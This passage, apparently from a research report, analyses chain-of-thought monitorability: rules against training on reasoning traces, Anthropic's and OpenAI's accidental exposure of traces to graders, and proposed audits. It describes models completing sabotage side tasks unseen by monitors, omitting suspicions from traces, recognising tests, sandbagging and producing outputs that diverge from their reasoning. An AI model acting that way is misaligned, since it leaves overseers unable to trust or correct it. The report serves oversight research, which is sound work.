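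Defenders of the rule can accept that some rewards are harmless and still prefer a ban, because a ban is easier to follow and an auditor only has to check what each grader receives. If rewards classified as harmless were allowed, the auditor would also have to work out which behaviour each task really rewards, including any it rewards by mistake. A developer that classified 99% of its 1,000 training environments correctly would still get 10 wrong, and a habit learned in those 10 could spread to the rest.

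The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, takes a softer line in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning traces to "look nice", and where appropriate to train them only to produce better outputs and actions. This test of a reward's purpose counts against a language reward meant to help readers, which Kaufmann and colleagues' framework treats as harmless. The test is also hard to audit, since a developer can nearly always argue that a reward improves outputs.

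Pressure to release a finished model is another reason to prefer a fixed rule. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion, covers both training on traces and neuralese, which is reasoning a model does in internal numbers instead of words. The opening post proposes judging models by results. Companies would use a model internally only if it could not complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers tried hard to bring out that ability.

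One respondent argues that staff would then have to fight over the evidence after colleagues had worked hard on a model the company wanted to use. Because retraining would be expensive, the respondent expects the company to deploy the model, perhaps after a little extra training to "fix" monitorability. The respondent adds that such tests cover only behaviours testers already know to look for, whereas a readable trace can reveal others.

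The reply defended a ban on neuralese architectures, and its argument is somewhat weaker when applied to rewards on traces. A developer can drop a reward from the next run much more easily than it can replace an architecture, and can try the reward on a small model first. But a model that has already learned to obscure its reasoning may still need retraining, and the pressure to release it would be the same. The proposer answered that a harmful technique is easier to get withdrawn once there is clear evidence against it. That is true, but OpenAI's experiment shows how training on the trace can hide that evidence.

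Another commenter doubted that anyone could turn a category as vague as "training on the CoT" into binding rules that authorities could enforce consistently. A ban on showing traces to graders is precise enough, but training can still influence the trace in other ways. The ban also needs sound processes to support it, as Redwood Research argues from Anthropic's accidents.

A ban could allow harmless rewards by exempting published programs that check only the form of a trace. An auditor can read a program that counts English words and confirm that it does nothing else, but can't do the same for a neural network that grades reasoning. Length penalties would need a tighter exemption, because a program that counts tokens can be easy to read and still force the model to reason in unreadable shorthand. The exemption could perhaps be limited to penalties like Mistral's, which apply only near the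 maximum length.

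## Anthropic's accidental exposure of reasoning to the reward

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had broken its practice of keeping reasoning traces out of rewards. A technical error had let reward code read the traces in about 8% of the RL episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. The same error had affected two earlier models, and a smaller error had already come to light. The incidents show how easily a developer can break the rule accidentally, but it is much less clear whether they damaged the traces.

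### The incidents

Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025, acknowledged that training had put some pressure on the reasoning traces of Opus 4 and the earlier Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic, 2025). This probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their traces. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure when it trained Opus 4, though it had moved away from it with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The lack of a strict policy casts doubt on Jeffrey Ladish's second-hand account, from March 2025, that Anthropic already had a policy of not training on the chain of thought.

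METR reviewed the risk report, and its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about how its training might make traces harder to monitor. Redwood Research attributes the exposure to unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on traces at all. Anthropic says the review supported training changes meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it was still avoiding training on the chain of thought.

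Anthropic accidentally departed from that practice with its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), published in February, reports that a technical error let the reward take reasoning traces into account in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all the affected episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse, and a disproportionate number of these episodes came late in training.

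Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview disclosed the larger error. It affected computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It had also been present during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so the February account of Opus 4.6 was incomplete. Anthropic also disclosed that, in another exception to its practice, filters that could read traces had helped select some of the supervised training data, which came from earlier models' transcripts.

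The error continued after Mythos Preview. A commenter on Redwood Research's post, citing later system cards, reports that it affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 and far fewer for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May.

### When exposure becomes a penalty

A grader can receive the trace without the trace affecting the score. For example, a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same reward whatever the model wrote while working on it. Training puts direct pressure on the trace only if a different trace could have changed the score for the same output.

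Commenters on Redwood's post disagreed about which had happened. One argued that the traces were irrelevant to the reward in the affected areas, because only task completion matters in office work or computer use. Others replied that a developer might naturally include some of its general standards for the model's conduct in a grader's instructions, which would lead the grader to penalize a stated plan to misbehave. Even a grader told to look only at task completion might mark down a trace containing a plan to cheat.

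Anthropic's account supports the reply. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Anthropic accepts that this would have applied some supervision to the traces. It does not say how many episodes were involved or what the preference models favoured.

Without those details, the 8% figure is compatible with very different amounts of pressure. Suppose a training run has a million episodes, 80,000 of them exposed. If preference models graded a quarter of the exposed episodes and lowered the reward in 1% of those because of the trace's content, 200 traces were penalized. If they graded all 80,000 and lowered the reward in 10% for that reason, the number is 8,000.

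The smaller error in Opus 4.6 would have exposed fewer than 100 episodes in a run of that size. But a model deciding how to handle a request about misuse is quite likely to discuss harmful material in its trace, and a safety-focused grader is quite likely to react to it. The episodes also came late, so less training remained to undo any effect. Redwood thinks even this error plausibly influenced the model's behaviour.

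### Opaque reasoning and secret-keeping

Anthropic considered two abilities that the larger error might have strengthened. The first, opaque reasoning, is completing a task without legible reasoning about it. The second, secret-keeping, is avoiding mention of something even when the model could easily write it down. For example, a model told never to reveal a code, including in its trace, must keep a secret but hardly needs to reason.

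Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's trace gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and it does not regard reading traces as a reliable way to detect attempted harm in general. But it believes that if Mythos Preview does not discuss a topic legibly in its trace, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic. Hidden reasoning of this kind would have to fit inside a single pass through the network. Mythos does much better at mathematics and programming when it can reason at length, so it would be much worse at working out a complicated plan if it kept the plan out of the trace.

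Part of the evidence comes from a test for hidden codes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained one copy of the base model on the original reasoning traces from 11,000 mathematics transcripts and another on paraphrases of them. If the model had stored information in its punctuation or choice of words, paraphrasing would have erased most of it, and the second copy should have done worse. The two copies performed about equally on a mathematics competition. In a similar test on Mythos, paraphrasing also did no harm.

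This is good evidence against a private code in mathematics, but weak evidence about the kind of damage a preference model would likely cause. A model that learned to leave an embarrassing thought out of its trace would easily pass the test, because paraphrasing can only remove information that the trace contains.

Tests of secret-keeping are more relevant to that possibility. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without making a monitor suspicious. With reasoning on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its trace 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In three settings, Anthropic measured how often each model completed the side task undetected.

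| Setting | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor can read the trace | Significantly below 18% | 18% |
| The model writes no trace | 26% | 16% |
| The model plans in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor | About the same as Opus 4.6 | 46% |

Opus 4.6 improved at sabotage only when the monitor could read its reasoning. It did no better with a hidden scratchpad, and worse with no reasoning trace. The most likely explanation is that its traces revealed less to the monitor. Training pressure on the content of the traces would be expected to cause this, but other kinds of training could too.

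In SHADE-Arena runs with long traces, Mythos Preview's rate of undetected success was about 3.8%, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Results on a second side-task test were mixed, and when an automated investigator tried to extract a secret password over long conversations, Mythos kept it less reliably than Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that Mythos may be better than Opus 4.6 at controlling its trace and evading monitors, but that this ability was still weak in absolute terms. The company was moderately confident that its monitoring would be reliable in most situations, and did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning.

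These tests are limited because the secret was in the prompt, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model already had. Anthropic also didn't fine-tune Mythos to find out how well it could hide a side task if trained to, reasoning that training directly against a monitor with access to traces would produce unrealistically good results. In other words, it expected such training to teach concealment, which is the concern behind the rule.

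The traces of Mythos still had some value as evidence. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model took over a research project that someone had already begun to sabotage in small ways. A later version of Mythos continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When it did so, it was much more likely than the other models to produce outputs that did not match its reasoning. Readers could notice this mismatch only if they had the trace.

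### Suspicions that stay out of the trace

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. If it writes in its trace that it suspects a test, researchers can discount the result. But recognising a test may take very little computation, so a model can do it without writing anything. Researchers then have to look at its activations.

Anthropic found evidence that Opus 4.6 recognized a well-known Anthropic experiment without writing that it had. Given a prompt in the experiment's format, an early version sometimes referred to instructions from Jones Foods, the fictional company in the experiment, although the prompt did not mention it. The final version stopped doing so in Anthropic's test, though Anthropic had not trained against this behaviour in particular. The researchers then used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, and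 its descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and often December 2024, the month the experiment was published. The tool can be wrong, but such specific details suggest that the model still connected the prompt with the experiment.

If a model writes less often that it suspects a test, the change is hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz suggests that such remarks should peak when a model is clever enough to notice a test but not yet clever enough to stop mentioning it. Anthropic recorded an improvement on its measure of written test awareness between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but warned that further internal and external analysis complicated the result.

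Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview deals separately with the model's unwritten awareness of tests and its unwritten awareness of graders in training transcripts. To see how much recognising a test affected behaviour, the company suppressed the internal representations associated with that recognition and reran its behavioural tests. Mythos became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but Anthropic saw only limited changes in deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Some of the model's good behaviour in tests therefore probably depended on recognising them. Anthropic relied more heavily on monitored use by its own staff, where there was no test to recognise.

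The problem continued in Opus 4.8. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*, a news summary, the model's activations showed awareness of being graded in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even when neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real deployment data from synthetic recreations 79% of the time, the same as Mythos Preview and up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic concluded that reading only the chain of thought may no longer be enough to monitor frontier models reliably.

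This evidence does not show that exposing traces caused the omission. Opus 4.8 had far less exposure than Mythos, and a model can leave out an easy inference because writing it down would not help. Still, the evidence means that a developer could fix every grader and still miss suspicions of this kind.

### Redwood Research's criticism

Redwood Research was less concerned about the effect on Mythos than about what the errors revealed about Anthropic's processes. It argued that after finding the smaller error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that traces could not reach the reward again. Instead, the larger error went unnoticed while several models were trained. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more common as companies hand more development work to AI systems, which tend to focus on what someone might check and could easily miss a fault like this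 one.

Anthropic partly agrees. It judged that the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos, but wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models.

Redwood conceded that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on the monitorability of reasoning traces, so protecting them had not been a top priority. It did not consider the incidents typical of the care Anthropic takes in its safety work, and it praised Anthropic for disclosing them. Redwood contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which it commended for apparently keeping its own traces out of training, though OpenAI later reported a similar accident.

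The concession is largely fair, but traces still mattered to Anthropic's safety argument, even though that argument did not formally depend on a trace monitor. Anthropic was moderately confident that testing would have revealed any consistent hidden goals in Mythos, partly because the model kept secrets poorly in its traces. If exposure had taught Mythos to keep its reasoning presentable, both the secret-keeping tests and ordinary reading of its traces would be less informative, which would weaken the argument.

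### What an audit would have caught

Redwood guessed that many teams were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could make this mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking every environment. It estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable check on new environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

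The simplest check is to pick episodes at random and look at exactly what each grader received. If a share $p$ of episodes is faulty and an auditor inspects $n$ of them, the chance of missing the fault is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes all look fine | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1% | 37% | About 300 |
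| 0.01% | 99% | About 30,000 |

An audit of 100 episodes would almost certainly have caught the larger error, which affected 8% of episodes, and missed the smaller one. This assumes that the auditor recognises every exposed trace. If the auditor overlooked half of them, the chance of missing the larger error would rise to only about 1.7%. Redwood's main worry was that the auditor might not know that graders weren't supposed to see traces, in which case a larger sample would not help.

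An auditor can catch rare faults with much less work by sampling more selectively. Exposure usually comes from an environment's code, so it should affect most or all of that environment's episodes. A developer with 1,000 environments could inspect one episode from each and find a faulty environment even if it supplied only 0.01% of the training. Redwood also suggested concentrating some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If the whole 0.01% fell in the last tenth of a run, it would make up 0.1% of that tenth, and sampling about 3,000 episodes from it would give a 95% chance of finding the fault.

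Redwood also proposed an automated test that can run at scale. It changes only the trace in a finished episode, then runs the reward function on the new version. If the score changes, the reward depends on the trace.

Some graders give slightly different scores each time they read the same episode, so the test has to compare the change in score with this variation. Suppose a preference model's scores for one episode have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the altered trace lowers the average score by 0.02. A single comparison would not show this drop. If the developer grades each version 50 times, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.01, and the drop begins to be distinguishable from noise. Redwood expected that a developer could usually detect any effect larger than the noise automatically.

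The test measures whether the trace affects the reward, which is more useful than knowing only that the grader received it. But the result depends on how the trace is changed. A preference model that penalizes plans to cheat may give the same score to two innocent traces, so a developer should also insert a plan to cheat and see whether the reward falls. A program that receives the trace but doesn't use it will also pass, even though someone might later replace that program with a grader that does.

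A commenter on the Redwood post argued that software engineers already have a standard solution in automatic tests run before serious deployment. For instance, the developer could put a unique string in a trace and block the training run if the string turned up in the grader's input. This test would catch exposure whether or not it was harmful, and developers could easily repeat it whenever the code changed.

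### Whether the accidents changed the traces

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the accidents were the main reason for any loss of openness in Claude's traces. He guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because training has in effect optimised against their traces, but he thinks most of this pressure came from sources other than the accidents. Claude does not distinguish sharply between its trace and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output, where graders are supposed to read it. What it learns from that grading could then affect the trace, a form of spillover.

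The other route he considers plausible is inheritance from earlier models, whose traces Anthropic uses as supervised examples when it starts training a new model's reasoning. Those examples may include cases where the older model clearly worked something out but did not write it down. Anthropic says this lineage goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. So the pressure on models like Opus 4 could still affect their successors, even if no grader had ever seen a trace from Mythos.

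Anthropic named the same two routes as possible reasons why Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not reliably mention their side tasks in SHADE-Arena. Results on that test across models do not fit a simple account in which more pressure on traces makes models better at keeping secrets. Opus 4, whose training had discouraged harmful content in its trace, was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task when its reasoning was on. Opus 4.6 avoided mentioning it much more often, although Anthropic had by then tried to remove that pressure. This is only weak evidence against the accidents as a cause, because the models also differ in capability and Anthropic changed the test's prompts over time.

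Opus 4.8 offers a somewhat better comparison because it came soon after Opus 4.7 and had much less exposure. According to the commenter on Redwood's post, the reduction made no significant difference to undetected success in SHADE-Arena or to a set of monitorability tests. This supports Greenblatt's view. But the commenter also noted that Opus 4.8 had less control over its trace than any Claude model in some time, as one might expect if models had been learning that control through exposure. Opus 4.8 may also have learned from the traces of exposed models, which complicates the comparison.

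Another reader suggested a test within a single model, which would avoid some of these problems. The larger error affected office work, computer use and some science tasks but not software engineering, so researchers could measure how well Mythos controls its reasoning trace in each area. Greater control in the exposed areas would suggest that the accident was the cause, especially if a model trained without the error showed no such difference. Similar results across all areas would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned in one part of training can spread to the rest.

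## OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning in GPT-5 models

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic disclosed the error in Mythos Preview's training, OpenAI reported a similar one. It had exposed the reasoning traces of several GPT-5 models to graders during RL, contrary to its policy. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI concluded that the traces had probably not become much harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed, but pointed out that OpenAI's tests could fail to detect that a model had stopped writing something it wrote only rarely.

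### What the graders read

The error affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models, but not GPT-5.5. SDP Noticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Spanish-language news report, lists three kinds of grader that received reasoning traces.

| What the grader did | Models | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|
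| Rewarded useful episodes | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Under 0.6% |
| Rewarded useful episodes | GPT-5.4 mini | Under 1.5% |
| Penalised unnecessary requests for confirmation | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | – |
| Penalised successful prompt injections | GPT-5.2 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini | Under 0.3% |

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the model reads, such as a web page, which the model then follows as if it came from the user.

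Redwood Research puts the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking at 1.5%. SDP Noticias gives 1.5% as the upper limit for GPT-5.4 mini, so one of the two may have confused the models. Both figures are well below the 8% in Anthropic's larger error.

None of the three graders was meant to judge reasoning, but the reasoning could have affected the scores each one gave. A grader that rewards usefulness might score a confident-sounding trace above one that describes the work as incomplete. A grader that penalises needless questions might lower the score if the trace includes a question about whether the model has permission to continue. The penalty for prompt injections most resembles the one that Baker and colleagues tested, because it applies to a failure that the trace may describe openly. But their monitor read only the trace, whereas OpenAI's graders read transcripts of whole episodes. If a model followed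 a planted instruction, its actions would still show this, so a clean trace alone would not avoid the penalty.

OpenAI found the error by running an automated scan on past training runs. The scan uses regular expressions (search patterns for text) to flag reasoning in the data that feeds into rewards. Automation helps when few episodes are affected, because a program can search all of them instead of a sample. But the scan could miss a reasoning trace that another model had summarised before the grader read it. A match also shows only that a grader received the trace, so OpenAI needed other evidence to find out whether this had done any harm.

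OpenAI removed the traces from the affected rewards, extended the scan and strengthened its internal processes. The error had gone unnoticed across several releases, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) came out on 5 March, two months before the disclosure. When OpenAI announced that it would report CoT controllability in its system cards from that model onwards, it also referred to its "ongoing commitment" not to put optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought.

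### How the monitorability score works

To look for damage, OpenAI relied largely on a score it had introduced in December 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind its 13 evaluations. In each evaluation, a monitor tries to predict something about a model's behaviour. In the version that isolates the value of the trace, the monitor reads the trace and some information about the task but does not see the final answer. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of the evaluations, describes the three kinds:

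- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests check whether the trace shows the steps needed to solve the problem. One uses physics questions for which the researchers have a list of the theorems that lead to the solution.
- Outcome-property tests check whether the trace predicts some feature of the final response, such as whether the model cheated.

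The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without the property that the monitor does not flag. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 coding episodes, and the monitor flags 16 of the episodes with cheating and 8 of the 80 without. The TPR is 0.8, the TNR is 0.9 and the score is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time but score 0, because its TPR would be 0. A monitor that flagged episodes by coin flip would score 0.25.

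Intervention tests need a correction, because a model may have given the hinted answer without the hint. The researchers therefore run each question many times with the hint and many times without it. If $p_1$ is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and $p_0$ the rate without it, the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused is

$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The monitor gets full credit if it flags at least this share. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) writes the corrected rate as

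$$\text{TPR} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of hinted answers flagged}}{R_{\text{effect}}},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a model picks wrong option B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 24 of 30 with a hint pointing to B. The rates are 20% and 80%, so $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.75, and the hint caused at least 18 of the 24 answers. If the monitor flags 12 of the 24 traces, or half, the corrected TPR is 0.5 divided by 0.75, or 0.67. With a TNR of 0.9, the question scores 0.6.

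The correction works only if the hint has an effect. If it has none, the hinted answer will still, by chance, appear more often with the hint than without it on nearly half the questions. The monitor will then appear to miss an influence that was never there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in April 2026. For each question, OpenAI uses 18 of the 30 runs in each group to check that the effect is large enough to count, meaning more than 1.96 times its standard error, and computes the score from the other 12. A rise from 20% to 80% would easily pass, while a rise from 20% to 30% would not.

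The change removed an apparent sign of damage. One December test concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a task. Its score fell late in a large RL run, as if the model had learned to sandbag without revealing it. The researchers read the samples and found that many wrong answers weren't the ones the hint had suggested, so the model was probably just making mistakes. Under the new method, fewer than 10% of questions had a usable effect from about step 600 onward, and OpenAI no longer reports a score for that part of the run.

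Leaving out a score is better than reporting a misleading one, but the test then can't show how a model would reason on the rare occasions when it still sandbagged. Other users of the score set similar limits. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), for instance, leaves out tests in which the intervention changes fewer than 5% of outputs. The score therefore measures a behaviour's visibility only when the behaviour is fairly common or researchers can produce it on demand.

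OpenAI's score also includes questions that a model can answer without writing any reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) derives a second version of the score that requires written reasoning to be monitorable only when the model needs it to reach the answer, and reports that monitoring can fail even then. OpenAI's score alone therefore cannot show whether a developer can no longer monitor reasoning the model needs or only reasoning it does not need.

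### OpenAI's evidence that little changed

OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning traces with graders that did not. The two kinds agreed with each other about as often as two graders that both lacked the traces but had slightly different prompts. By this measure, seeing the traces affected grades about as much as slightly rewording the prompt.

This rules out a large effect. If the usefulness grader had regularly rewarded confident traces, for example, the two sets of scores should have diverged. The comparison tells us less about small effects. Redwood suggests that graders with different prompts might disagree on 3% of episodes, in which case an extra 1% caused by the trace would be hard to notice. Grading more episodes would not entirely solve this, because some pairs of prompts naturally produce more disagreement than others. OpenAI would need to average over many prompts.

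The rate of disagreement also doesn't show whether access to the trace raises or lowers scores. Random changes in both directions add noise but don't push the model towards any particular way of reasoning. Far fewer changes can still put steady pressure on the model to avoid a subject if they always lower the score when the trace mentions it.

OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score over the affected stages of training and found that it stayed fairly constant, broadly as it had in normal training. In December, OpenAI had found that RL at the scale of its largest runs did not materially reduce monitorability, according to the survey *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026). The same work found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. So if traces lengthened during the affected stages, the extra text could have offset a small loss elsewhere and kept the overall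 score the same.

Comparing two training runs is better than tracking the score within one, because the score in a single run might have risen if the graders had never seen the traces. OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected. It did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the comparison would have been more valuable because developers rely on traces most when a model reasons at length.

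Finally, OpenAI ran several experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning traces during RL, to see how much pressure it took to change them. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of the experiments applied pressure to more samples than the accidental grading had reached in any released model.

These experiments are the best evidence that the accident was too small to matter, because they directly test the effect of the pressure. Redwood found them compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured. But the effect depends on more than the number of samples. It also depends on how often the trace changes the score, by how much, and how easily training can change the property in question. A model might learn to leave out a particular kind of remark much faster than it learns a more confident tone, or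 the reverse.

### Redwood Research's review

Redwood estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It had also read *Monitoring Monitorability* and found no major problem with the score. Its remaining concern was remarks too rare to affect the score.

Redwood illustrates this with a model that has a goal of gaining power and mentions it in 0.1% of the traces that graders read. The grader lowers the reward in those episodes and ignores the trace in all others. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but still has it. Nothing else about its reasoning changes, so the monitorability score stays the same and the two sets of graders almost always agree.

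Redwood estimates the share of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training that this would involve by multiplying 1.5% by 0.1%, and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correct product is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. In a run of a million episodes, the grader would read 15,000 traces and penalise 15, not 150. If the 1.5% is replaced with the 0.6% that SDP Noticias reports, the grader would penalise at most 6.

The larger number does fit another case, in which access to the trace changes 1% of the affected scores. Redwood uses this case to estimate an upper limit. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the affected episodes would contain 150 billion, and 1% of those is 1.5 billion. For the example about hidden goals, the figure would be 150 million.

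The correction weakens one part of the argument. Redwood believes OpenAI's RL runs are so large that even 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of one may involve more training than almost all published research on how quickly RL damages monitorability. A tenth of that amount may still exceed many academic experiments, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI treats the size of its runs as commercially sensitive.

Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the accident taught the models to suppress remarks about power-seeking or other worrying topics. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought its example was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood adds that staff, or models searching transcripts for anomalies, may have read enough traces to notice such remarks if they appeared 0.1% of the time. This is a good argument if OpenAI looked at traces from before the model could have learned to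 suppress the remarks. Later traces would contain none whether the model had learned to suppress them or had never made them.

Even if the example were true, a monitor might still stop the model from doing damage. Redwood expects that the model's plans for a harmful action would probably still be visible in a trace, much as they would have been without the accident. The developer would lose early evidence of a bad goal, which could prompt an investigation before the model acts. This loss would matter more for deciding whether to trust the model at all than for blocking a particular sabotage attempt. It is a serious loss because developers already have few other ways to find such goals. The monitorability score was not designed to detect it.

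Redwood's confidence also depends on how far it trusts OpenAI. OpenAI staff shared a draft before publication and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood thought the report looked very reasonable if the remaining gaps would favour OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if claims without published evidence were ignored. If OpenAI had selected the evidence to reassure readers, Redwood did not find the report convincing at all. OpenAI could make its case less dependent on trust by publishing how often and in which direction the graders disagreed, with examples of those episodes.

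### How much pressure does harm

In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the penalty could apply to any episode, and the monitor's assessment of the trace changed the reward by design. When OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models, graders saw a small share of traces, and most of what was in them probably didn't affect the grades. But OpenAI trained its released models on a very large scale, so a small share can still include many episodes.

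One way to compare cases is to convert them to an equivalent number of full penalties, meaning changes from the highest score to the lowest. Let $N$ be the number of episodes, $e$ the share that graders saw with the trace, $a$ the share of those in which the trace changed the score, and $d$ the average size of the change, with a full penalty counted as 1. The dose is then

$$D = N \times e \times a \times d$$

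For a million episodes, Redwood's possibilities give these results:

| Case | $e$ | $a$ | $d$ | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare remarks about bad goals | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1 | 15 |
| The same, with SDP Noticias' limit | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1 | 6 |
| Slight shifts of one point in ten | 1.5% | 1% | 0.1 | 15 |
| Reversals in 1% of scores | 1.5% | 1% | 1 | 150 |

The rare remarks and the slight shifts have the same dose but could have quite different effects. Fifteen full penalties for one kind of remark all push in the same direction, while a slight shift on 150 episodes might affect many features of a trace, and some of those changes might cancel out. Redwood expects that this broader pressure would probably change the monitorability score if it did serious damage. To predict harm, developers therefore need to know what the penalty targets as well as the dose.

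Redwood assumes that weak pressure has an effect proportional to its strength. If the trace's influence on the reward is one ten-thousandth of the total variation in reward, training on 10,000 episodes would change the trace about as much as one episode whose reward depended only on the trace. This follows from the basic policy gradient when each update is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but leading companies may know more.

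Some training methods could amplify the effect of weak pressure. With DeepSeek's method, if all the attempts at a problem would otherwise score the same, deducting 0.1 points from one because of its reasoning trace has the same effect as deducting a full point. OpenAI may not use this method.

A remark could also survive training because it is rare. If a model mentioned a bad goal in 0.1% of its episodes, a run of a million episodes would contain about 1,000 mentions. With 1.5% of traces exposed to the grader, it would penalise about 15 of them. Many of the other 985 would occur in episodes where the model did the task well, so training would reinforce them. The 15 penalties might teach the model very little, unless it learned a more general lesson, such as to avoid anything that sounds worrying. I would be surprised if so few penalties usually had that effect, but nobody has measured it.

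An experiment on how the effect depends on the amount of penalisation would have to target rare remarks directly. Researchers could train a model to mention some harmless goal in 0.1% of its traces, penalise the mention in a fixed share of episodes, and count the penalties needed to make the mentions rarer. Repeating this with other shares, penalty sizes and models would show whether the effect is proportional to the amount of penalisation. Redwood has asked OpenAI for variations of its experiments that would test properties like these.

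OpenAI could also look for the loss in models it has already trained by comparing traces from checkpoints before and after the affected stage. It would need about 47,000 traces from each checkpoint to reliably detect a drop in a remark's frequency from 0.1% of traces to 0.05%, and an automated reader could process that many. The search would have to cover worrying remarks in general, because nobody knows in advance which ones a grader might have discouraged.

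For the graders, Redwood proposes a simpler measure: the average difference between scores given with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would estimate the pressure in units that other developers could compare. But the average can be tiny even if the grader penalises one rare subject every time, so a developer would also need to examine the episodes with the largest differences.

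### Inheritance from earlier models

Fixing the graders does not necessarily undo what a model learned from them. Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes uses earlier models' outputs for supervised training, so a successor could inherit an affected model's omissions, as at Anthropic. A scan of the successor's rewards would not detect this. GPT-5.5's clean result therefore rules out direct exposure, but the model could still have inherited omissions if OpenAI trained it on text from an affected model.

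Supervised training could pass on a habit more efficiently than RL because the model learns to reproduce every token of an example instead of learning from one score per episode. Omissions are particularly hard to find in supervised training data, since each trace may look normal even when something is missing from the dataset as a whole.

A reader of Redwood's review argued that supervised training could harm monitorability even if the earlier model's traces were fine. Examples of tidy reasoning might teach a model to make its trace look nice, when it would otherwise have learned to reason openly about bad goals. The reader was unsure how much this matters in practice, because without such examples a model might start RL by writing traces in the style of its ordinary answers, which would be little better. The reader guessed that supervised training would not matter much if it came before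 RL and did not itself make the model misaligned.

That guess depends on RL being able to replace the inherited habit. RL might restore reasoning that helps the model solve problems, because traces that include it earn more reward. A remark about a bad goal doesn't help with the task, so including it wouldn't earn more reward. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on traces with all mentions of a chosen subject removed and another on the unedited traces. They would then give both copies the same RL and count how often each mentions the subject.

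## Using a model's internal activations as a reward

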